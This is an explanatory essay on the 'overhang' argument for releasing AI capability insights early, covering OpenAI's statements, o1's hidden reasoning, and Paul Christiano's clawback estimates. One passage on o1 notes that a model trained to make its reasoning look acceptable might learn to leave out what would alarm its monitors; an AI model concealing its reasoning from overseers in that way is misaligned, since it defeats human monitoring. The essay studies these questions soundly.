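# The overhang argument for publishing AI capability insights early

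## What an overhang is and what early publication is supposed to prevent

According to the overhang argument, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make its arrival safer if they find and reveal powerful techniques early, while the computers that can run them are still much less powerful. If the same techniques were discovered years later, on far larger computers, AI could suddenly surpass human ability before anyone had time to study it or prepare.

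An overhang is a stock of unused resources or undiscovered techniques that would let AI capability rise quickly once someone supplies a missing piece or lifts a restraint. Some leaders of OpenAI have argued for using up that stock gradually, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, included a version of the idea in a 2023 statement of the company's plans. Some AI safety researchers have made similar arguments. Critics reply that this just speeds up a technology that both sides consider dangerous.

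### One technique, two dates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest machine available to AI developers has 1 unit of computing power in year 0 and triples in power every year. Suppose also that a technique, so far unknown, gets ten times as much out of any machine, and that researchers find it in either year 1 or year 4. This example uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, as a stand-in for capability.

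| Year | Machine | Effective compute, discovery in year 1 | Effective compute, discovery in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 810 | 810 |
| 5 | 243 | 2,430 | 2,430 |

The discovery multiplies effective compute by ten whether it comes early or late, but the early jump, from 3 to 30, should do less harm than the late one, from 81 to 810. Suppose AI reaches human level at 100 and is far beyond it at 800. If the discovery comes early, AI reaches 100 soon after year 2 and takes nearly two more years to reach 800. If it comes late, AI passes both levels on the day of the discovery.

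A timeline is the time left until AI reaches a stated level, such as human-level ability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and people now usually call it slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. In the example, early discovery cuts the timeline from four years to about two and lengthens the takeoff from a day to nearly two years. Both routes are at 810 in year 4, so the total time is the same. Early discovery replaces about two years before human-level AI with about two years alongside it, which helps only if the later years are more useful for making AI safe.

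These numbers favor the argument, though, because they are based on machines growing at the same pace whatever researchers discover. If the early success attracts investors, and machines quadruple every year from then on, AI reaches 100 a little before year 2 and 800 well before year 4. The world then loses just over two years before human-level AI and gains one and a half years between 100 and 800.

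When the late discovery happens matters even more. Suppose nobody would have found the technique until year 10. Larger machines alone would have brought AI to 100 soon after year 4, and the climb to 800 would have taken nearly two years anyway. Finding the technique in year 1 brings the whole sequence forward by about two years without making the takeoff any longer. So the argument works for discoveries that would otherwise have come at a bad time, and it is hard to know in advance which those are.

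The technique also might not do anything on a small machine. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cautions that some algorithmic improvements only become available, or only become the best choice, at larger scales. Such a technique would go unused from year 1 until machines were large enough.

### How the word changed its meaning

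"Overhang" first described what happens when software arrives late. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI and then to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

Whether an overhang forms depends on what is holding AI back. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will occupy about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power to spare for more copies, and the supply of hardware will limit how fast anything further can happen. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years while researchers are stuck. When they succeed, they can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg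 called this surplus a "hardware overhang", and he concluded that a late but smooth singularity is hard to defend coherently.

The post's passage on policy also contains a precursor of the early-publication argument. Sandberg wrote that anyone who expects a late, sharp explosion should try to remove the software limits now. He thought this was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. He also raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, but doubted that anyone would want to. So from the beginning, the same worry supported both speeding up software insights and slowing down hardware.

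*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) kept the meaning and called it "computing overhang", in which cheap hardware is already available and AIs copy themselves across it until they outnumber people. According to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, lists Bostrom's reasons why recalcitrance might be low for AI. The last missing insight might arrive when everything else is ready, a machine might quickly absorb what humanity has written, or a project might buy far more hardware. Bostrom's time scale differed from the current one, since he considered a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and only moderate if it took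 a few years.

The obvious objection is that people don't usually leave useful resources unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* compares a hardware overhang to leaving money on the table, since the makers of any promising AI would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get. A commenter in the reading group similarly argued that an AI would surely have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and language models have since borne this out. Another participant suggested that the ability to use a resource might come in a discrete jump, but conceded that someone would still have to explain the jump.

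This seems right as far as it goes, and it usefully narrows the concept. An overhang can persist only if ignorance or prohibition keeps people from using the resource.

Once people began to propose pausing AI, discussion of overhangs focused mainly on prohibition. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the usual scenario, in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train new systems with much more computing power than before, and capability rises sharply. The unused resource in this scenario is computing power for training AI, whereas Sandberg had worried about computing power for running it.

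Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. A reader of AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 10,000 specialised chips, and that the finished model could run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies. Stein-Perlman replied, also at AI Impacts, that people had lately used "overhang" less often in this sense. He still thought the mismatch worth noticing, because one training run could produce a capability nobody had before, and anyone with a copy of the model could then run it many times over.

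An overhang might also come from ignorance of better algorithms. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. This is weak evidence for an overhang, because the algorithmic gain averages about a doubling every year over the fifteen years, and nothing in the example indicates that it came in a leap.

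Because the term has so many uses, Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to avoid it or define it every time. He had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a concept he considered useless. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement is meaningless unless someone specifies the methods. His best candidate for a definition was that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

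One commenter proposed distinguishing two kinds of overhang. Before human-level AI, the overhang is the chance that somebody invents an algorithm good enough to reach that level without the biggest affordable training run. After human-level AI, it is the extra intelligence such an AI could get from the same computing power by improving its own algorithms. A few months later, in *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman used "overhang" to mean leading labs' ability to raise their systems' capabilities quickly if they wanted to and were allowed to. He suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

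### The business meaning

In 2026 a different use of the term spread well beyond AI safety. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report that promotes the company's programme for governments, defines a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI gauged the gap by how much text models generate while reasoning about users' requests. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this text as the median user on the same paid plan. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the gap as one between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the concept kept coming up at the Davos meeting that January. By September, Mollick (2026) was complaining in *The Overhang* that focusing only on future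 AI overlooks how much existing models can do.

The business meaning of "overhang" has nearly the opposite logic from the safety meaning. In *Frontier Overhangs*, a business analysis of the proposal to slow frontier development, Thompson (2026) observes that slower improvement in models would reduce the overhangs that rapid improvement has created. In the safety debate, slowing down is supposed to build up an overhang.

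The two senses of overhang can overlap. Thompson attributes much of the appeal of Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, to changes in its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. A harness is a technique, so if a cheap new one could suddenly make existing models far more capable, that would also be an overhang in the safety sense, regardless of how well customers were using the old harness.

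### Which meanings the argument needs

The case for early publication depends on an insight overhang, in which the machines exist but a technique that is findable and takes few resources to use is still undiscovered or known to only a few people. It also depends on machines continuing to grow while the technique is missing. If the machine in the table had stayed at 3 units, the discovery would have taken AI from 3 to 30 in any year, and waiting would not have made the jump more abrupt.

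The argument applies less directly to a compute overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, where developers could make training runs larger but have not. Impressive results persuade companies to spend more on training, and that spending uses up the overhang. The easier it is to run many copies of a model, the worse a late discovery would be, because more strong systems could appear at once. The argument does not depend on the gap between what models can do and what customers do with them.

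Stein-Perlman's analysis makes the overhang idea harder to apply to publication. He thought it far too strong to claim that slowing AI always creates an overhang, and one of his counterexamples was a slower spread of ideas. This fits his definition, because a lab that lacks an idea cannot scale up at will, as it could on the day a ban ended. An insight overhang has no such end date, and it leads to a jump in capabilities only if the idea suddenly reaches someone with a lot of computing power, through a discovery, a leak or a release, and is easy to apply. Ideas that arrive in pieces or take years of engineering to use produce no jump, however long people keep them quiet.

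### Four acts under one name

"Moving early" or "being open" can refer to at least four acts, with different effects on an overhang. People on both sides speak of these acts as if they were one decision.

- Doing research sooner. This is the only act in the table, and it involves no publication. A company that finds the technique in year 1 and keeps quiet has used up the overhang for itself. Everyone outside still faces a jump on the day the company releases something or a rival works out the trick.
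- Releasing products. Customers and governments meet the system, and its makers learn how people use and abuse it. Sales also pay for larger machines. As *Cruxes for overhang* points out, a lab that trains models without releasing them still learns how to build stronger ones. It could also share them privately with safety researchers. Preparing society seems to require wide use, although frightening demonstrations might do part of the job.
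- Publishing evidence of capability, such as test results, demonstrations, or the bare fact that an approach works. Outsiders learn what is coming without getting the recipe. Rivals learn where to dig.
- Publishing methods. This hands the technique to everybody with a machine. It does the most to prevent a latecomer from stumbling on it alone, and the most to increase the number of people who can build dangerous systems.

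Similar distinctions appear in older writing on openness. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate matters with different consequences. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, divides information about AI into technical (papers, data, source code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the make-up of ethics boards) and recommends judging each separately.

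An argument for one of the four acts may not support the others. Someone who wants governments to have more warning can favour publishing test results but oppose publishing methods. A person who trusts one careful laboratory might want it to do the research early and tell nobody. The two-date example by itself supports only earlier discovery and use. To justify publication, a proponent must also argue that the technique would otherwise stay with a few people and then spread at a worse time. Publishing evidence of capability is harder to judge, because a regulator can use a test score as a warning while a competitor uses it as a research lead.

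## OpenAI's case for moving early and in public

OpenAI's version of the overhang argument takes up one sentence of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement that Sam Altman wrote and OpenAI published in February 2023. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, which Altman defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He pictured four possible futures, in which AGI arrives soon or late and takeoff is then slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the "safest quadrant" was an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff. The reasoning goes in three steps:

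1. If AGI arrives sooner, less unused computing power will have piled up by then.
2. With a smaller compute overhang, takeoff is likely to be slower.
3. A slower takeoff gives developers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and gives everyone else more time to adapt.

Altman also thought that shorter timelines would make coordination easier. He didn't explain why, but a footnote suggests a reason. Building AGI seems to take so much computing power that the world will know who is doing it, and that would become less true as computing got cheaper.

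If AGI arrived late and takeoff was slow, there would be even more time, so the three steps can't show that early arrival is good in itself. Altman's claim must be that a late arrival with a slow takeoff is hard to get, because delay tends to make takeoff faster.

The first step also depends on what "compute overhang" means, which Altman left undefined. Stein-Perlman uses the term for the room to scale up training runs quickly. In that sense, an AGI built soon after 2023 would have arrived with a lot of overhang, because developers were far from the largest runs that money could buy. The step is more plausible in Sandberg's older sense, the surplus hardware on which a newly invented AGI could run, because that surplus grows with every year of delay.

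The second step assumes that a hardware shortage would slow takeoff, but Altman expected it to do so only for a while. He wrote that AI that can speed up its own development might change things surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. Any time gained would therefore come near the beginning of takeoff.

A company may also be unable to bring about the one of the four futures it prefers. It can make AGI arrive earlier, but it has much less control over how fast takeoff is. If takeoff will be fast for reasons unrelated to hardware, hurrying only replaces a late, fast takeoff with an early, fast one, which is the worst of the four futures.

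Altman expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and he suggested that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. He didn't discuss how such a limit fits with his worry about overhangs. If chipmakers kept producing chips while the limit was in force, lifting it would release the kind of stock he wanted to use up.

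It is unclear whether OpenAI still displays the overhang passage. Copies that readers posted on forums in 2023 include it, but a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's own page does not. In the 2023 copies, the passage appears once in a footnote and once between paragraphs. Those copies also repeat several other sentences between paragraphs, apparently because the original page displayed them as large pull quotes. The 2026 copy lacks those sentences too, and it keeps the markers for two footnotes but not the notes. It is therefore probably incomplete, and nothing shows that OpenAI removed the passage.

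### The separate argument for small steps

In the same statement, Altman also argued for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of slightly stronger systems and learning from each. He thought planning for AI without that experience was very hard, because most expert predictions had been wrong. If OpenAI released weaker systems first, it could watch how they behaved in the real world. Governments would have time to write rules, the economy could adjust, and people could work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were fairly low. He hoped to avoid situations where humanity has "one shot to get it right".

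This argument doesn't depend on an overhang, since it would apply equally if chips stopped improving tomorrow. It supports taking small steps but gives little reason to take them early. If every developer began the same series of releases two years later, the steps could be just as small and people could learn just as much from each one. The case for starting early needs a further claim, either that waiting would make the steps bigger, which brings back the overhang, or that a less careful company would otherwise go first.

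Iterative deployment depends on lessons from weak systems still holding for strong ones, and on releases not speeding up competition so much that nobody has time to apply those lessons. Altman acknowledged the second risk, listing "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible costs of deployment. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the costs came to outweigh the benefits, but he gave no test for when they had. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the promise to an oil company's pledge to reform once climate change becomes a crisis.

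### How much openness the statement supports

Altman's two arguments mainly support doing research sooner and releasing products. He also gave some support to publishing evidence of capability, since he thought it important to tell the public about progress and wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

The statement offers much less support for publishing methods. Altman wanted people to use AI widely, and he mentioned open-sourcing models, which lets anyone download and run them, as one way to encourage this. But in a footnote he wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to find safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits. Customers who use a model on OpenAI's servers can learn what it does without getting the model itself or learning how it was made.

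When OpenAI does research early but keeps its methods secret, it smooths its own progress more than the industry's, because a rival can still make a sudden jump.

### GPT-4 and Sutskever's changes of mind

OpenAI's practice soon matched the footnote. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published many test results and some demonstrations. But it disclosed essentially nothing about the training data, hardware or methods, as James Vincent reported for The Verge in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. In its technical report, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for the lack of detail.

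Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for the secrecy "as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to build the same thing. He also told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition.

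When OpenAI began in 2015, Sutskever and his colleagues promised to "freely collaborate" with others. Vincent asked why the company had changed its approach, and Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to open-source AGI if it is going to be unbelievably potent, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He accepted that people would learn more about the models if more researchers could study them, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for that purpose. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, told Vincent that this kind of openness has practical value because people can't easily tell where a model will fail if they don't know what data went into it.

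Sutskever's reasoning conflicts with the strongest form of the overhang argument, which favours telling everyone what works. He worried about what people could do with a powerful technique once they had it, while people worried about overhangs are more concerned about what happens if others get it later, on bigger machines. Both dangers can be real, and which matters more depends largely on how soon others would find the technique on their own.

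Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build AI far beyond human ability without selling products along the way. In late 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He said people need to see very powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine. This changed his position on building superintelligence in private, but it was not a return to open publication, since people can watch a system work without learning how to build one.

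### What OpenAI showed with o1

The clearest case of OpenAI revealing a new capability insight came in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to use it well through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

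OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9%. OpenAI initially released only an early version of o1, o1-preview, which solved 45%, so the public saw evidence of a stronger system before anyone outside the company could use it. OpenAI also published charts in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Rivals thus learned that the approach worked and that there were two new ways to turn computing power into capability, though OpenAI did not publish the details of the training method.

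OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. Its announcement cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works best if developers don't train the reasoning to look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to leave out whatever would alarm people. OpenAI didn't want to show customers unfiltered reasoning, so it hid the reasoning rather than training it to be presentable.

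OpenAI presented o1 as a better product that might also be easier to make safe, and did not appeal to an overhang to justify the announcement. The accompanying *o1 System Card*, a safety report, mentions the company's "commitment to iterative deployment" only to explain that OpenAI keeps refining its models.

Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to giving a motive for disclosure in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalls that he and a colleague saw the first convincing results for reasoning models in mid-2023, and that he spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people to what the results meant. He doesn't claim that this led to the o1 announcement. He writes that OpenAI hid the model's reasoning mainly to protect the ability to monitor the model, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying it by training on its reasoning.

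If his dates are right, OpenAI knew the approach would scale more than a year before it told the public. During that time, the technique was an insight overhang for everyone else. Although OpenAI did the research early, it released the evidence late by the standard of someone who wanted to warn the world as soon as possible. A critic of early publication would count the delay as a benefit, because it kept rivals from starting sooner.

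### Smooth progress becomes an assumption

By 2025 OpenAI justified gradual release differently. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published that March, therefore concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It contrasts this with the view that AGI will come as a sudden leap, in which case people can only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of such caution.

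In 2023, Altman had hoped that moving early would help make takeoff gradual. In its 2025 post, OpenAI instead started from the belief that progress is gradual and used it to defend releasing products. The post doesn't mention overhangs, which is unsurprising, since nobody needs to hurry to make progress smooth if it will be smooth anyway. Its argument supports releasing systems as they become available but gives no reason to build them sooner.

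Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019, beginning with a small version. That looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than the alternative to it.

A more basic objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), MIRI asked what "continuous" progress could mean here. AI Impacts counts progress as continuous if new results fit the trend extrapolated from past data. But OpenAI expected that, within a few years, AI would start to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. MIRI thought this reasonable, but only because of new processes such as AI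 improving itself, which past trends don't capture. Predictable change can also be unsafe, since people may be able to predict that it will lead to chaos.

MIRI seems right that gradual progress is not enough. Trial and error works if each step is small enough for people to check and repair before the next one, and smooth progress can still be too fast for that. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that for riskier future models it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools the AI had developed and keep the AI itself private.

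### Disclosure without the overhang

In 2026 OpenAI again used the word "overhang" prominently, but only in its business sense. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, applied it to nations and warned that those slow to adopt AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse.

Meanwhile OpenAI became more public about its plans to automate its own work. In autumn 2025 it announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met this goal by its own measurements and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

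According to the post, by mid-August 2026 AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI said it published these figures because people need to understand where frontier AI is heading if they are to have a meaningful say in how it develops. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. This democratic argument supports publishing evidence, though OpenAI made clear that it would still protect proprietary information. The argument justifies publication better than the 2023 one did, because an informed public can be valuable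 whether or not there is unused computing power, and informing the public doesn't require anyone to build AGI sooner.

In an essay published the same day, Pachocki gave two reasons for OpenAI's speed. The company focuses on automated research because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and he thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that defenders will need them against dangerous AI. Yet he wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Jeremy Kahn, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), found the argument about defenders circular, since its answer to dangerous AI seems to be more powerful AI.

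The two positions are compatible if defenders need strong models but not the fastest possible progress. It matters more for the overhang argument that Pachocki recommended slowing down without warning that unused computing power might build up in the meantime. One could read his advice as the second half of Altman's plan, in which developers move early and then slow down when the danger is near, but Pachocki didn't present it that way.

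He also made a remark that weakens the case for an insight overhang. He thinks researchers discover new algorithms largely while scaling up, because algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. If so, researchers will usually find a technique at about the time they have the machines to exploit it, and large insight overhangs should be rare and hard to use up early.

Compute overhang no longer appears in OpenAI's main public explanations of its approach, judging by the 2024 announcement of o1, the 2025 post on safety and the two posts of September 2026. Altman and his colleagues may still believe in it, and OpenAI has made many other statements. But the company's current reasons for gradual release and public disclosure are a different argument.

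In 2026, OpenAI came closest to addressing the old overhang worry when it reported figures on its own restrictions. On August 7, it tightened security around Astra, its most advanced model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, it will shift to others, and that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where it goes.

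This is one week at one company, but it gives some evidence of what a slowdown would do. The chips stayed in use, so research elsewhere in the company continued during the restriction, and OpenAI could presumably have moved most of them back to Astra once it ended. A limit on one kind of model can therefore leave a compute overhang for that model while progress continues on others.

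## Christiano's case: time lost now is partly returned later

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until early 2021, made a more careful version of the overhang argument in 2023. He agreed with critics that speeding up AI leaves the world less time to prepare, but he argued that slower progress later returns some of that time, and that time is more valuable later. He made this argument, with rough numbers, in two posts and in an exchange with critics on an online forum.

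### Money that hasn't arrived yet

In the earlier post, Christiano defends his own work. Between 2017 and 2020, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. He thought alignment researchers had to build this basic method before they could study where it fails. But RLHF also made AI more useful and easier to sell, and some people who were worried about AI safety thought he had done more harm than good.

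Christiano replied that RLHF had so far mattered little to profits, and that others would have developed it once it did. Critics disputed this after ChatGPT's success. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have gone on underestimating language models and spent less on them. When they noticed their mistake, spending would have shot up from a lower starting point. Christiano said he would much rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

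One reason to want a higher price for the first transformative AI is that it leaves less room to increase spending afterwards. Suppose nobody can pay more than $100 billion for a training run. If the first transformative AI cost $10 billion, its makers could then spend ten times as much, but if it cost $1 billion, they could spend a hundred times as much, and the systems that follow could be much stronger. The overhang here is money that people haven't spent because they don't know what it would buy.

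### Dry tinder

Christiano argued in his other post that researchers should share what they learn about the abilities of language models, even if this helps others build stronger ones. He thought so mainly because he expected public understanding to matter much more than the faster progress. He also argued that faster progress, particularly on language model agents, does less harm than it appears to.

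An agent of this kind is a language model inside a program that lets it work through a task in steps, use tools and respond to the results. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars to make language models larger. Christiano asked what would happen if they spent only millions on agents and agent design turned out to matter a lot. A little more money could then make every existing model much more capable. He compared this neglect to "dry tinder".

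A neglected field still has easy improvements left to make. As models become more valuable, investors will pay people to work on the field, whatever anyone does now. The newcomers will quickly make the easy improvements first and apply them to stronger models than today's. If somebody has already made those improvements, only the hard ones will be left, and the same money will buy slower progress.

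Some of the lost time is also regained later because AI progress depends on training engineers, building products and making chips, none of which can be sped up much. Impressive AI does speed them up, but Christiano thought that making AI look a year better today would bring them forward by less than a year. AI then gets ahead of the engineers, products and chips it needs to keep improving, and its progress slows until they catch up.

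Christiano expected the lost time to be returned most fully when an idea is quick to apply and fairly obvious. If progress is slow only because nobody has thought of RLHF, or of letting a model reason in writing before it answers, somebody will soon think of it and the field will catch up quickly. But being obvious also makes such ideas less important, because if a rival would have had the idea next month, revealing it today speeds AI up by a month at most.

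Christiano thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly supported his view that time lost now is partly returned later. He had heard some people argue the opposite, that success attracts money and talent, which produce more success, and he conceded that the question isn't completely straightforward.

A researcher at AI Impacts was less sure and told him about unpublished work that compared two simple models of technological progress. In the first, technology follows an underlying trend, and an unusually large advance reveals little about how advanced the technology will be years later. If that is right, nearly all the time lost to an early advance is regained later. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so a large one brings every later milestone closer and none of the lost time is regained. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to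 have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which fits the second model.

The researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also left out the possibility the researcher thought most realistic, that a field has a limited stock of advances and slows down as it uses them up. Christiano's dry tinder is such a stock. The result is still a reason to doubt that lost time is normally returned later in technology.

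### What the numbers have to be

Suppose that revealing a technique speeds AI up by *d* days now. Slower progress later returns a share *r* of those days, which is the clawback. Each later day is worth *v* times as much as a present one. Measured in present days, the world loses *d* and gets back *v* × *r* × *d*, so the net value is

*d*(*vr* − 1).

The disclosure breaks even if *vr* equals 1 and does net good if *vr* is higher. Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5 for language model agents and that *v* was about 2. On those figures, speeding AI up by ten days now gives back five days later, each worth two of the days lost, so the gain cancels the loss.

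| Clawback *r* | Days returned for ten lost | *v* needed to break even | Net value if *v* = 2, in present days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none is enough | −10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 1.1 | +8 |

Christiano was sympathetic to any estimate of *r* from 0 to 0.9. If *v* is 2, the result ranges from losing all ten days to gaining eight, so by his estimates, faster progress on agents could be good or bad. He drew the same conclusion and called himself ambivalent.

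The invented example at the start, in which researchers find a technique in year 1 or year 4, shows how much *r* depends on what other people would have done. For the same technique, *r* is 1 if machines grow at the same pace either way, about 0.7 if the early discovery attracts investors, and 0 if nobody would otherwise have found the technique until year 10.

The value of *v* is just as uncertain. Christiano's figure of 2 was for technical safety research, and he said it could be much higher in many cases. He expected many more people to work on the risks as they became pressing, and to have access to systems that resembled the dangerous ones. For government policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two doublings would make *v* equal to 4. With *r* at 0.5, speeding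 AI up by ten days would then produce a net gain worth ten days at their current value.

The formula makes this case for acceleration look stronger than it is, because it treats all the returned days as equally late. The high values of *v* apply only if the slowdown comes near the end. If taking the easy gains in 2023 slowed progress mostly in 2024, the world regained the time well before the period when Christiano thought it would be most valuable.

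Christiano also considered what happens once AI systems do much of the research. A late day then becomes more valuable, because AI can get more safety work done in it. It also becomes harder to win back, because AI can make up for a missing improvement faster. He thought these effects cancel. For instance, if AI makes all research five times as fast, *v* rises fivefold, *r* falls to a fifth, and *vr* stays the same. But the effects cancel only if AI speeds up safety research as much as research on making AI more capable.

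### Why the average clawback is zero

Christiano notes an important limit on the argument in a footnote. If every kind of progress happened one day sooner, the entire history of AI would happen one day sooner, and no time would be returned later. So *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. If it is positive for some kinds, it must be negative for others, meaning that speeding AI up by a day through those kinds brings powerful AI closer by more than a day.

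Suppose that software and hardware each account for half of AI progress. If *r* is 0.5 for software, it must be −0.5 for hardware. Ten days of extra speed from better chips would then bring powerful AI fifteen days closer, and with *v* at 2 the net value would be −20 days. The loss grows as late time becomes more valuable, because the extra five days come out of the late period.

Christiano expected *r* to be above zero in fields with little investment, which can easily expand later, and below zero in fields that already have a lot. In 2023 he thought it was probably positive for all software progress and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. That makes sense if chips are the bottleneck. Nobody can make up for a missing chip factory in a few months, so opening one early adds to progress without using up gains that people would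 have rushed to make later.

Buying existing chips has a different effect from making better ones. Christiano imagined AI labs buying every available graphics processor at once. They could train bigger models the next year. For another such increase, they would have to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more processors, and for the one after that, somebody would have to build new factories. Each step would take longer than the last, so the later slowdown would make up for some of the time lost to early spending.

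So the clawback can't justify moving fast in general. At most, it can justify shifting effort towards neglected software, and even then the benefit can be offset. If a company releases a new software product and spends the revenue on chip factories, it gains from a positive *r* on the software but loses from a negative *r* on the hardware.

### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano's most favourable example, in the same post, is a thought experiment in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk from AI.

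Developers would have been spending so much that they could hardly have scaled up further. More progress would have required a lot of human labour, which is slow and easier to regulate. AI would also have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving fewer to run extra copies. If AI had then begun to improve itself, Christiano thought the process might well have run several times more slowly. The world would have lost ten years of preparation between 2012 and 2022, but he didn't think it had used those years well enough to outweigh the benefit of a slower process.

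The example is so favourable because it advances only the software. Researchers get the methods of the 2020s while chips stay at their 2012 level, and the shortage of chips then slows progress. But a working GPT-4 would have been a powerful reason to build more chip factories, and by Christiano's own rule, *r* for hardware is well below zero. The slowdown would have lasted only until chipmakers responded.

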